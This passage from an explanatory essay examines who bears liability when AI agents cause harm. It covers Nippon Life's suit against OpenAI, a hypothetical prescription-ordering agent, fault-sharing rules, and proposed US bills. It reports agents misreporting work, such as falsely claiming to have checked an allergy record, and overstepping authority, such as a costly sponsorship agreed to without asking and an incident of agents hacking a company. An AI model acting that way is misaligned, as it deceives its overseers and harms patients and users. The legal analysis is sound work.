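ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen the case, arguing that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. She filed it herself, followed by 21 more motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. On February 13 the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that her "second thoughts" were not a valid reason. By then she had started a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it. She filed 44 motions and similar papers in that case, along with requests that the court accept disputed facts as established.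 One filing cited a decision that does not exist.

Nippon Life makes three claims against OpenAI:

- *Tortious interference with a contract*. OpenAI, through ChatGPT, knew about the settlement and induced Dela Torre to break it.
- *Abuse of process*. Dela Torre used the courts to take revenge on the insurer, and OpenAI helped her.
- *Unlicensed practice of law*. ChatGPT gave legal advice and drafted court papers in Illinois without a license.

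The insurer wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order that would stop OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. The punitive damages are 33 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has suggested that punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more will rarely be constitutional. Dela Torre is not a defendant, as National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) points out. Nippon Life claims that OpenAI shares legal responsibility for her abuse of process as a "joint tortfeasor". If the court agreed, OpenAI would normally owe compensation for all the harm from that abuse, even though Dela Torre filed every paper.

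On May 15, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own case could decide whether her arguments were appropriate. OpenAI also argued that the insurer should complain about the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to the summary in Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), and that a tool that predicts likely text can't have the knowledge that tortious interference requires (Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026)).

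In its reply, Nippon Life shifted its focus from ChatGPT's state of mind to OpenAI's. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports its argument that OpenAI showed its intent through the way it trained the model, and knew about the conversations because it monitors them. The insurer later pointed the court to OpenAI's own account of an incident in which its agents hacked another company. OpenAI had called the agents "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon Life finds hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only predicts words. OpenAI answers that persistence isn't the same as wanting a result.

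If OpenAI counts as knowing whatever a user types, then a developer might also count as knowing whatever is in its agent's access log, including that the agent never opened an allergy record. A patient could then accuse the developer of fraud, not just carelessness. But a court will probably want evidence that a person at the company knew, or that the company deliberately avoided finding out.

Kalish explains that Illinois has two statutes relevant to the claim about practicing law. The Attorney Act, from the 1800s, bars unlicensed people from practicing law, and a 1917 act bars corporations from providing legal services. The 1917 act is the obvious one to use against a company, but Nippon Life relied only on the Attorney Act. This makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that the law regulates people and that ChatGPT isn't one. Courts often let claimants correct a complaint, so the omission may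 not defeat the claim.

The other two claims, interference with a contract and abuse of process, are harder to prove than Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* suggests. The paper considers them more promising because, it says, they require only that ChatGPT foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed someone else. But by the insurer's own account of Illinois law, the interference must be intentional, and abuse of process requires an improper motive.

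The Stanford article argues that a product liability claim would be better, because OpenAI could have built ChatGPT to refuse to draw legal conclusions about a particular user's case. Such a claim avoids the question of intent, but Illinois has generally not allowed product liability claims for purely financial losses since *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank* (1982), and the insurer's main loss is its legal bills. The patient in the prescription case wouldn't have this problem, because the drug caused a physical injury.

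Nippon Life has a fairly good case on foreseeability. People who ask for a court motion usually intend to file it, and Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice until October 29, 2025, well after most of the filings the complaint describes.

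Nippon Life will find it hard to show that ChatGPT changed what Dela Torre did. She already wanted to undo the settlement four days before her lawyer replied, and she had his correct advice when she chose to believe ChatGPT instead. The insurer has a stronger claim about the number of filings. It argues that someone with no legal training and painful hands could not have produced so many papers alone, which seems likely. A court could therefore decide that ChatGPT caused many of the later filings but not the first motion.

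Dela Torre also had more warning than the clinician, who had no expert telling them that the agent was wrong. Pierga (2026) reports in *GPT, Esquire* that in January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind the Chicago court, wrote that people without lawyers must still "shoulder responsibility" for the accuracy of what they file. But they owe that duty to the court, and it doesn't decide whether the company that helped them is liable to the other side. The OpenAI case was still pending on October 9, 2026, and the judge does not appear to have ruled on the company's motion since.

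### Dividing the $200,000

Suppose the patient sues all three parties and a jury finds the clinician 20 percent at fault, the hospital 30 percent and the developer 50 percent. Under *several liability*, each pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can collect the whole $200,000 from any of them, and whoever pays more than its share has to recover the excess from the others. If all three can pay, the final shares are the same under both rules. The shares differ if no one can collect from the developer, perhaps because it is bankrupt or has no assets in the country.

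| Rule | Can the developer pay? | Clinician | Hospital | Developer | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Yes | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Several | No | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several | Yes | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several | No | $80,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

In the last row, the court divides the developer's missing $100,000 between the clinician and the hospital in proportion to their fault, two to three. Not every state does this. Without that reallocation, a hospital that had paid the patient in full could recover only the clinician's $40,000 and would bear the other $160,000 itself.

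Under several liability, the patient bears the risk of a missing defendant despite having done nothing wrong. Joint and several liability shifts that risk to the remaining defendants, which can be harsh on a clinician who was only 20 percent at fault. Shifting it to the hospital is easier to defend, because the hospital chose the developer and could have asked for proof of insurance.

Many American states have compromised. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses but only several liability to losses such as pain. The patient's $200,000 is for treatment and missed earnings, so any of the three defendants could have to pay all of it. If the jury added $100,000 for pain, the clinician would owe at most $20,000 of that. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole sum only if its share of responsibility exceeds 50 percent, so the developer in this example would narrowly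 avoid this. Florida has abolished joint and several liability for most negligence claims. In Europe, Article 13 of the product liability directive keeps a manufacturer liable to the patient for the full loss whatever the clinician did.

Several liability also gives defendants a reason to blame someone who isn't in court. In many states a jury can assign fault to an absent company, and nobody pays that share. If the patient sued only the hospital, the hospital would try to show that the developer was mostly at fault, and the developer wouldn't be there to dispute it.

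If the hospital employs the clinician, it is liable for the clinician's 20 percent as well as its own 30 percent, so it owes $100,000 under several liability. Under joint and several liability, it would owe the full $200,000 if the developer couldn't pay. The employment relationship gives the patient a better chance of collecting the clinician's share, even though the jury hasn't found the hospital any more careless. However, many American doctors are independent contractors, and a hospital isn't automatically liable for their mistakes.

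In principle, an employer that pays for harm caused by an employee's carelessness can recover the money from the employee. The House of Lords allowed this in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), after a driver reversed a truck into his father, a fellow employee. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to use it in ordinary cases. American hospitals rarely seek repayment from their staff either, and one insurance policy often covers both the hospital and its staff.

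### Contribution and indemnity

A defendant that has paid more than its share can recover the excess from the others through a claim for *contribution*. If the hospital pays the patient $200,000 and the clinician is not its employee, the hospital can claim $100,000 from the developer and $40,000 from the clinician. The patient doesn't have to wait for this dispute to end.

If the developer settles with the patient for $60,000 before the trial, the amount the patient can still collect from the hospital and the clinician depends on the state. Some states subtract the amount paid, which leaves $140,000 to collect, so a low settlement makes the hospital and the clinician pay more. Courts in these states usually require the settlement to be in good faith, and then protect the settling party from contribution claims. Other states subtract the developer's share of the fault, which leaves $100,000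 to collect and gives the patient $160,000 in total.

*Indemnity* moves the entire loss from one party to another. Courts sometimes grant it without a contract. In *Adamson v Jarvis* (1827), one of the oldest English examples, an auctioneer sold cattle and other goods for Jarvis, who had falsely presented them as his to sell. The true owner made the auctioneer pay, and the court ordered Jarvis to reimburse the auctioneer. The shop owner who sold a customer's painting could make a similar argument against the company behind the agent if the agent's report counts as the company's statement.

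The clinician would find it harder than the auctioneer to pass on the loss. The auctioneer was liable without having been careless, but the clinician would owe the patient damages only for carelessness. American courts usually allow a careless defendant to claim only contribution, so the clinician could expect to pass on at most part of the loss.

### How contracts move the final cost

The hospital's contract with the developer can override these shares between the two of them. If the hospital employs the clinician and has already paid the patient $200,000, its final cost depends on that contract.

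| Contract term | Developer pays the hospital | Hospital's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| None on this point | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer's liability limited to one year's fees of $30,000 | $30,000 | $170,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the developer for injuries to patients | $0 | $200,000 |
| Developer indemnifies the hospital for false reports | $200,000 | $0 |

Many courts won't make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly requires it, so the hospital might recover less than the last row shows if the promise didn't mention the hospital's own mistakes. Some courts also refuse to enforce a limit on liability for gross negligence or fraud.

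None of these terms binds the patient. If the patient sues the developer and wins $100,000, the developer has to pay before it can use the hospital's promise to recover the money. The promise is worth nothing if the hospital is insolvent, which is why large customers often ask for proof of insurance as well as an indemnity.

A small clinic will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms, while a large hospital group may be able to negotiate. Two developers with equally unreliable agents could therefore pay very different amounts for the same injury.

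## What rules have been proposed for dividing the fault?

The last example assigned 20 percent of the fault to the clinician, 30 percent to the hospital and 50 percent to the developer. Those shares were invented, and courts give jurors little help in choosing such numbers. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* suggests considering how risky each party's conduct was, whether the party knew about the risk, and how closely the conduct was connected to the harm. Economists, legal scholars and legislators have proposed more definite rules.

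### What each precaution costs

The Hand formula, B < P × L, comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Hand held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours and so had to bear part of its own loss. He was judging a party that had suffered harm, as a court might judge a shop owner who approved the deletion of the shop's own records.

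Suppose that one approval in 10,000 rests on a false allergy check and leads to a $200,000 injury. (This is far worse than the earlier invented rate, which gave an average loss of 40 cents per order.) The expected loss is then

P × L = 1/10,000 × $200,000 = $20 per approval.

As before, opening the record costs $4 of a clinician's time, and using software to confirm that the agent opened it costs about a cent. People sometimes misread records, so we assume the clinician catches 80 percent of the errors. The software misses some too, for instance when the agent opens the record but misreports it. The table shows the cost of the precautions plus the remaining loss, per approval, for two versions of the software.

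| Precaution | Total if the software catches 70% | Total if the software catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Clinician only | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Software only | $6.01 | $2.01 |
| Both | $5.21 | $4.41 |

Each precaution passes Hand's test by itself, but whether both are required depends on how much risk the software leaves. If the software catches 70 percent of the errors, $6 of expected loss remains. The clinician's check would prevent $4.80 of that for $4, so it is still worthwhile. If the software catches 90 percent, only $2 remains, and the check would cost $4 to prevent $1.60. With these numbers, the check stops being worthwhile once the software catches more than 75 percent.

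If both precautions were required and nobody took either, the clinician and whoever left out the software check were both careless, but not equally. The clinician skipped a precaution worth four times its cost, while the weaker version of the software check would have been worth 1,400 times its cost. The stronger version would also have made the clinician's check unnecessary, so it would be odd to put most of the fault on the clinician for failing to make up for a missing one-cent check. Jurors don't have to compare precautions this way, but the comparison is a good reason to give the clinician the smaller share.

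The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a related idea, the *cheapest cost avoider*. A court or legislature places the loss on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, whether or not that party was careless. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff refined the test to choose the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them, and to act on the result. The clinician doesn't know the error rate and can't change the software, so this test points to the vendor or the hospital.

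The cheapest-cost-avoider rule points more strongly to the vendor if the software is expensive to build. A clinic that paid $20,000 a year for its own log check and placed 5,000 orders a year would spend $4 per order, as much as the clinician's time costs. A vendor can spread the same expense over hundreds of customers. But if the vendor offered the check and the hospital switched it off, the hospital would be the cheapest cost avoider.

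### Classifying the harmful step

Yao proposes starting from the record of what the user and the agent did. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains joint action through plans that fit together. In Yao's view, current AI systems don't really share plans with people, but they behave enough like partners that users trust them and supervise them less. Harm can follow when the agent's actions depart from what the user has in mind.

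A court would classify the particular step that caused the harm, and could classify other steps in the same incident differently.

| Relationship | Example | Comparison in existing law | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user controls every step | Using a calculator | Ordinary product liability | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| The AI chooses how to reach the user's goal | An agent arranges a speaking slot | An independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the method |
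| The user acts on the AI's information | A lawyer files AI research | A professional relying on a consultant | Depends on whether the AI showed its sources and uncertainty |
| The AI drifts towards a goal nobody gave it | A companion chatbot starts encouraging self-harm | An employee who abandons the job to do something else | The developer |

To classify a step, the court would put four questions to the log, the timestamped record of messages, tool use and approvals:

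1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of intermediate goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? An action crosses one if it is irreversible, affects a third party, has legal consequences or reaches outside the user's ordinary environment.

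Yao applies this to Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. The organizers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Heyneman had set the goal, but the agent chose an expensive way to reach it without asking him. Yao would therefore consider holding the developer or deployer liable for not including a spending limit or confirmation step. Heyneman would bear some fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make payments.

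The four questions work less well for the prescription. The clinician set the goal of renewing it, sending the order was an obvious way to do so, and the agent had permission to send orders. The order affected a patient and might be impossible to reverse, but the agent asked for confirmation and got it. A court that asked only these questions would find nothing wrong, because they cover whether the user approved the action but not whether the user was misinformed. It would help to add a fifth question about whether the log supports what the agent told the user before the approval.

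### Showing uncertainty and sources

Yao partly fills this gap with a separate rule for people who act on an AI's information. A professional who relies on a consultant has to question the advice, but can do so only if the consultant says how certain the advice is and what it is based on. Yao would therefore require developers to show sources, confidence estimates and warnings about unusual cases whenever someone might rely on a recommendation for an important decision. A developer that left these out could be liable for negligent misrepresentation.

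For example, if someone sued over the loss in *Mata v. Avianca*, the developer might be liable if the program had presented invented cases as ones it had retrieved, with no sources or warnings. If the program had instead labeled them as unverified text, with an instruction to check a legal database, the lawyers would bear most of the fault.

The ordering agent resembles the program that hid its uncertainty, since it reported completing a check it had never made and gave no links. Yao's rule would probably shift much of the clinician's fault to the developer, or to the deployer if the hospital had designed the message. The clinician might keep some of the fault, because a professional still has to exercise judgment and the record was easy to open.

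Yao combines these ideas in a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would define how much care a developer owes. An agent would have to

- describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it,
- show its sources and uncertainty,
- recheck at important moments that it is still pursuing the user's goal, for instance by verifying facts before stating them, and
- keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

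The ordering agent met the first requirement only in form and failed the second. It arguably also failed the third, because it made a claim about the allergy record without verifying it. This standard is much easier to apply than one that examines the model's training, because a court would not need to know how the model produced the false report.

A user could give up some protection by switching on automatic approval. Yao would count that choice against the user if it was informed and specific, but wouldn't treat it as permission for everything the agent might do. A user who tells an agent to send replies automatically, for instance, hasn't authorized it to invent accusations about someone.

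### Objections to the framework

Displaying confidence helps only if the numbers are *well calibrated*, meaning that statements marked 99 percent certain are right 99 percent of the time. If such statements are right only 90 percent of the time, users will encounter ten times as many errors as they expect, and may check less than they would with no number. A developer could also defend itself by arguing that a clinician who saw "95 percent" accepted a one-in-twenty risk.

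A confidence score also doesn't suit the allergy check. The agent either opened the record or it didn't, and a percentage would be one more claim that the clinician couldn't verify. Scores are more useful for real uncertainty, such as whether a rash is an allergic reaction.

Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests, that displays of uncertainty may overload them, and that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions or users' behavior. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives some support for more detailed confirmation requests, but many harmful actions still got through even with the best design.

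Another objection concerns the comparison with employees. Yao excuses users when an AI drifts, by analogy with the rule that an employer isn't automatically liable for an employee who abandons the job for their own purposes. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI without legal duties can't commit one, so the comparison requires courts to pretend that it did.

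This criticism is fair, but it weakens the comparison more than it weakens Yao's result. An employee who acts outside the job to cause harm remains personally liable, while an AI can't pay anyone. Yao therefore has to rely on product liability to make the developer pay, and a court could apply that without treating the AI as an employee.

### Logs as evidence

The framework depends on logs that a likely defendant usually controls. At least three could matter in the prescription case. The hospital's record system shows who opened the allergy entry, the ordering software shows what the agent did and what it displayed, and the developer may hold the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The hospital may want to produce its log to blame the vendor, but the same log could show how many orders the hospital expected each clinician to approve in an hour.

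Yao suggests treating missing, selective or self-serving logs as evidence of a defective design. A court could assume that the missing records were unfavorable, or require the company that controlled them to disprove the claim. This goes further than the current rule in US federal courts, where a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if a party lost them to keep them from the other side. The rule also covers only records that the party should have kept because it expected a lawsuit, so a company that never recorded anything can often avoid it.

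Yao's approach seems fair for a developer or a large hospital that decides what its software records. It would be harsh on a small clinic that accepted a vendor's default settings, so the vendor should bear the consequences in that case. There is a real risk that companies will withhold evidence, as the dispute over Tesla's crash data showed.

At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended preserving agents' written reasoning, or "chain of thought" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). The reasoning could show whether the ordering agent had tried to open the record and failed. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what led to its answer, so a court should trust the hospital's access log more.

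### Comparing Yao with Operational Agency

Yao focuses on the interaction that led to the harm. Mukherjee and Chang look further back, to how people built and deployed the system, and treat the AI's behavior as evidence about those people. They use a causal graph to show how each choice contributed to the result. The graph can also include companies that *fine-tune* a model (train it further for a particular purpose). They apply the method to five cases, including a collision involving a self-driving car and a group of companies whose algorithms fix prices.

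A graph of the prescription case might start with a training process that rewarded completed orders, pass through the vendor's missing log check and the hospital's target of 60 renewals before lunch, and end with the clinician's approval. This would give jurors much more information than the clinician's signature alone. But they couldn't use the graph or Yao's four questions to decide whether the missing check deserves 20 percent of the fault or 60 percent. The cost calculation is more helpful for setting that share, if someone knows the error rate.

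The methods also require different evidence. Using the hospital's access log to establish what happened might take an afternoon, but finding out why the model misreports its work could take years of dispute over training records. It therefore makes sense to begin with Yao's approach and use Operational Agency if the developer's share of the fault remains in doubt.

Mukherjee and Chang also describe a Roman rule that based a master's liability on what he had authorized. He was fully liable for a transaction that a slave made on his direct orders. If the transaction only concerned property that the slave managed, his liability was capped at the value of that property. An approval looks like a direct order, so copying this rule would increase the clinician's liability in the very cases where the agent had misled them. Any modern version would have to consider what the user knew when approving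 the action.

### Strict liability for developers

Strict liability would spare courts much of this inquiry into what a careful developer would do. A developer that had to pay for every injury caused by its agent's false reports would bear the $20 expected loss itself, so it would have good reason to add a one-cent check. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the general point that liability encourages companies to test for risks and build protections before release.

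The legal scholar David Vladeck, whom Yao cites, argued in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable way to assign losses from advanced AI. At the September hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He also noted that existing criminal laws, such as those against hacking, can be hard to apply because they may require proof of intent.

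The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model bill that would make the developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, and deployers and end users would be exempt. The bill would probably not help the patient, because a single allergic reaction presumably wouldn't count as catastrophic harm.

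A separate model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, with shares based on how much each contributed to the harm. This fits the prescription case better, although courts would still have to measure each contribution. The bill would also void business-to-business contracts that pass a leading developer's liability on to others.

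One objection to strict liability is that developers who pay for every injury will raise their prices. On the figures above, the increase would be about $20 per approval if the developer does nothing to prevent errors, and about $6 with the weaker software check. This is partly an advantage, because unreliable agents would become expensive. But the developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether a customer uses it to order drugs or to plan meals, so it can't easily charge each customer according to the risk.

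A stricter rule for developers could also make hospitals less careful. If a hospital blocked the agent's access to allergy records and the developer had to pay anyway, the hospital would have less reason to restore the access. A legislature could prevent this by letting the developer recover the hospital's share afterwards, but a court would still have to divide the fault.

Yao thinks strict liability compensates victims better when no usable record of the interaction exists. But if the developer or deployer should have kept that record, Yao would count its absence against that party, which makes the two approaches fairly similar.

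Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes an opposite proposal, which would give companies immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure. Companies might then be more open about how often their agents misreport checks. But the injured patient would have to recover the money from the hospital or the clinician, or go without, so immunity would need to come with another source of compensation.

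### The AI LEAD Act

California's AB 316 removes one defense but doesn't set anyone's share of the fault. The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would go much further. It would make a developer liable for harm caused by careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product, and strictly liable for a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous. Someone claiming careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a design, so a developer could not easily argue that false reports are separate from its product.

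A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the AI or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. It could also be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent, outside the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. If a solvent developer was already a defendant, the court would have to dismiss from the case a deployer that had neither modified nor misused the AI.

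In the prescription case, the vendor of the ordering software would count as a developer, and the patient could argue that including the missing log check would have been a reasonable alternative design. The vendor could therefore be liable under the bill. The hospital and the clinician would not be, because the hospital used the agent as intended and approving a proposed order is also an intended use. The patient could probably still sue both for negligence under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

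This rule agrees with the cost calculation if the vendor could have added the check for a cent. It works badly if the hospital caused the problem, for example by expecting 60 approvals in a morning. Setting that target is careless, but it probably doesn't count as modifying the AI or intentionally misusing it.

The bill could also be harsh on a clinician in independent practice, because it counts anyone who uses an AI for their own personal or commercial purposes as a deployer. If the vendor went bankrupt, a court could make the clinician pay everything the vendor would have owed, possibly the full $200,000, even if it had been reasonable to trust the agent. The clinician could try to recover the money from the vendor, but would probably get little of it back.

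The bill, S. 2937, covers financial losses as well as injuries, so a shop owner could sue over deleted sales records. It contains no rule about a claimant's own carelessness, so a court would have to decide, perhaps by borrowing state law, whether the owner's failure to check should reduce the award. The bill would also forbid developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, which might cancel a clause capping a vendor's payment at one year's fees. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier.

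As of June 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 showed no action on the bill beyond its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, would treat deployers in much the same way.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, or AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), on July 21, 2026. It would require large online platforms to let people use AI agents from other companies for tasks such as shopping and managing accounts. The agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

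Senator Warner's June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require an agent to act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person". The agent would also have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, and keep real-time records of its actions that the user could ask to see. The provider would have to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply.

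Under the draft, neither a contract nor any "form of user consent" could waive these duties, so a company could not argue that a user gave up the right to a careful agent by approving an action. If a shop owner's agent falsely reported that some marketplace listings were duplicates, the owner's approval of the deletion would not excuse the breach.

The draft bill would be less useful for getting compensation. It would hold a provider responsible for "a pattern or practice" of violations by an agent, so one false report might not be enough. The FTC could count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, but a fine doesn't in itself repay the person who lost money. The patient would gain nothing from the bill, because its duty to avoid foreseeable harm protects only the user, and a hospital's internal ordering system isn't the kind of large consumer platform it covers.

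The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill as introduced doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization. Its example is an agent told to book "a good hotel in New York" that chooses a much more expensive one than the user expected. A case where the user was misled into approving the action would be even harder to settle, because the user did authorize it.

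| | AI LEAD Act | AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or provider | Liable for careless or defective products | Must register, and take measures to make its agents comply |
| Deployer | Liable for modification or misuse, or if the developer can't answer for the harm | No general rule; large platforms must admit registered agents |
| User | No duty to check, but may count as a deployer | No duty to check, but counts as a provider if running their own agent (June draft) |
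| Who can enforce it | Injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General | The FTC |
| Last reported stage | Senate Judiciary Committee | Senate Commerce Committee |

Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, but their sponsors could reintroduce them.

### Other bills in Congress

Hawley has also introduced a bill with Senator Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). When Hawley announced it, he described AI companies as liable for reckless design and users as liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. Recklessness is a much higher threshold than negligence. If Congress applied the same rule to prescriptions, a clinician who believed a plausible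 report would almost certainly not be liable, but a developer that had merely been careless would also avoid liability.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). This could help the patient, who is a third party, more than a bill that protects only users. The draft Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on deployers as well as developers (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). That duty would cover a hospital that gave its clinicians too little time to check orders, whereas the AI LEAD Act probably would not.

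### When the responsible party can't pay

The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to cause conflicts over who pays. That may depend on an insurance *exclusion*, a clause that removes a type of loss from a policy. Suppose a small vendor owes a patient $100,000 but has only $40,000, and its insurance policy excludes errors by AI. If each party pays only its own share, the patient loses $60,000, even though the court has divided the fault correctly.

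If a vendor is insolvent and its insurance excludes the claim, the AI LEAD Act might make the hospital liable in the vendor's place. If the hospital's own policy has the same exclusion, the hospital would have to pay from its own funds. A hospital has good reason to read a vendor's insurance policy before buying an agent, but an individual clinician or shop owner will rarely be able to do so.

Yao reports that insurers have started selling policies specifically for AI, and suggests lower premiums for companies whose agents ask for confirmation and keep reliable logs. An insurer could then charge more for an agent that lacks the allergy check, before anyone is hurt. Yao accepts that when the liable party is uninsured and can't pay, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would protect the victim better than a more accurate division of fault.
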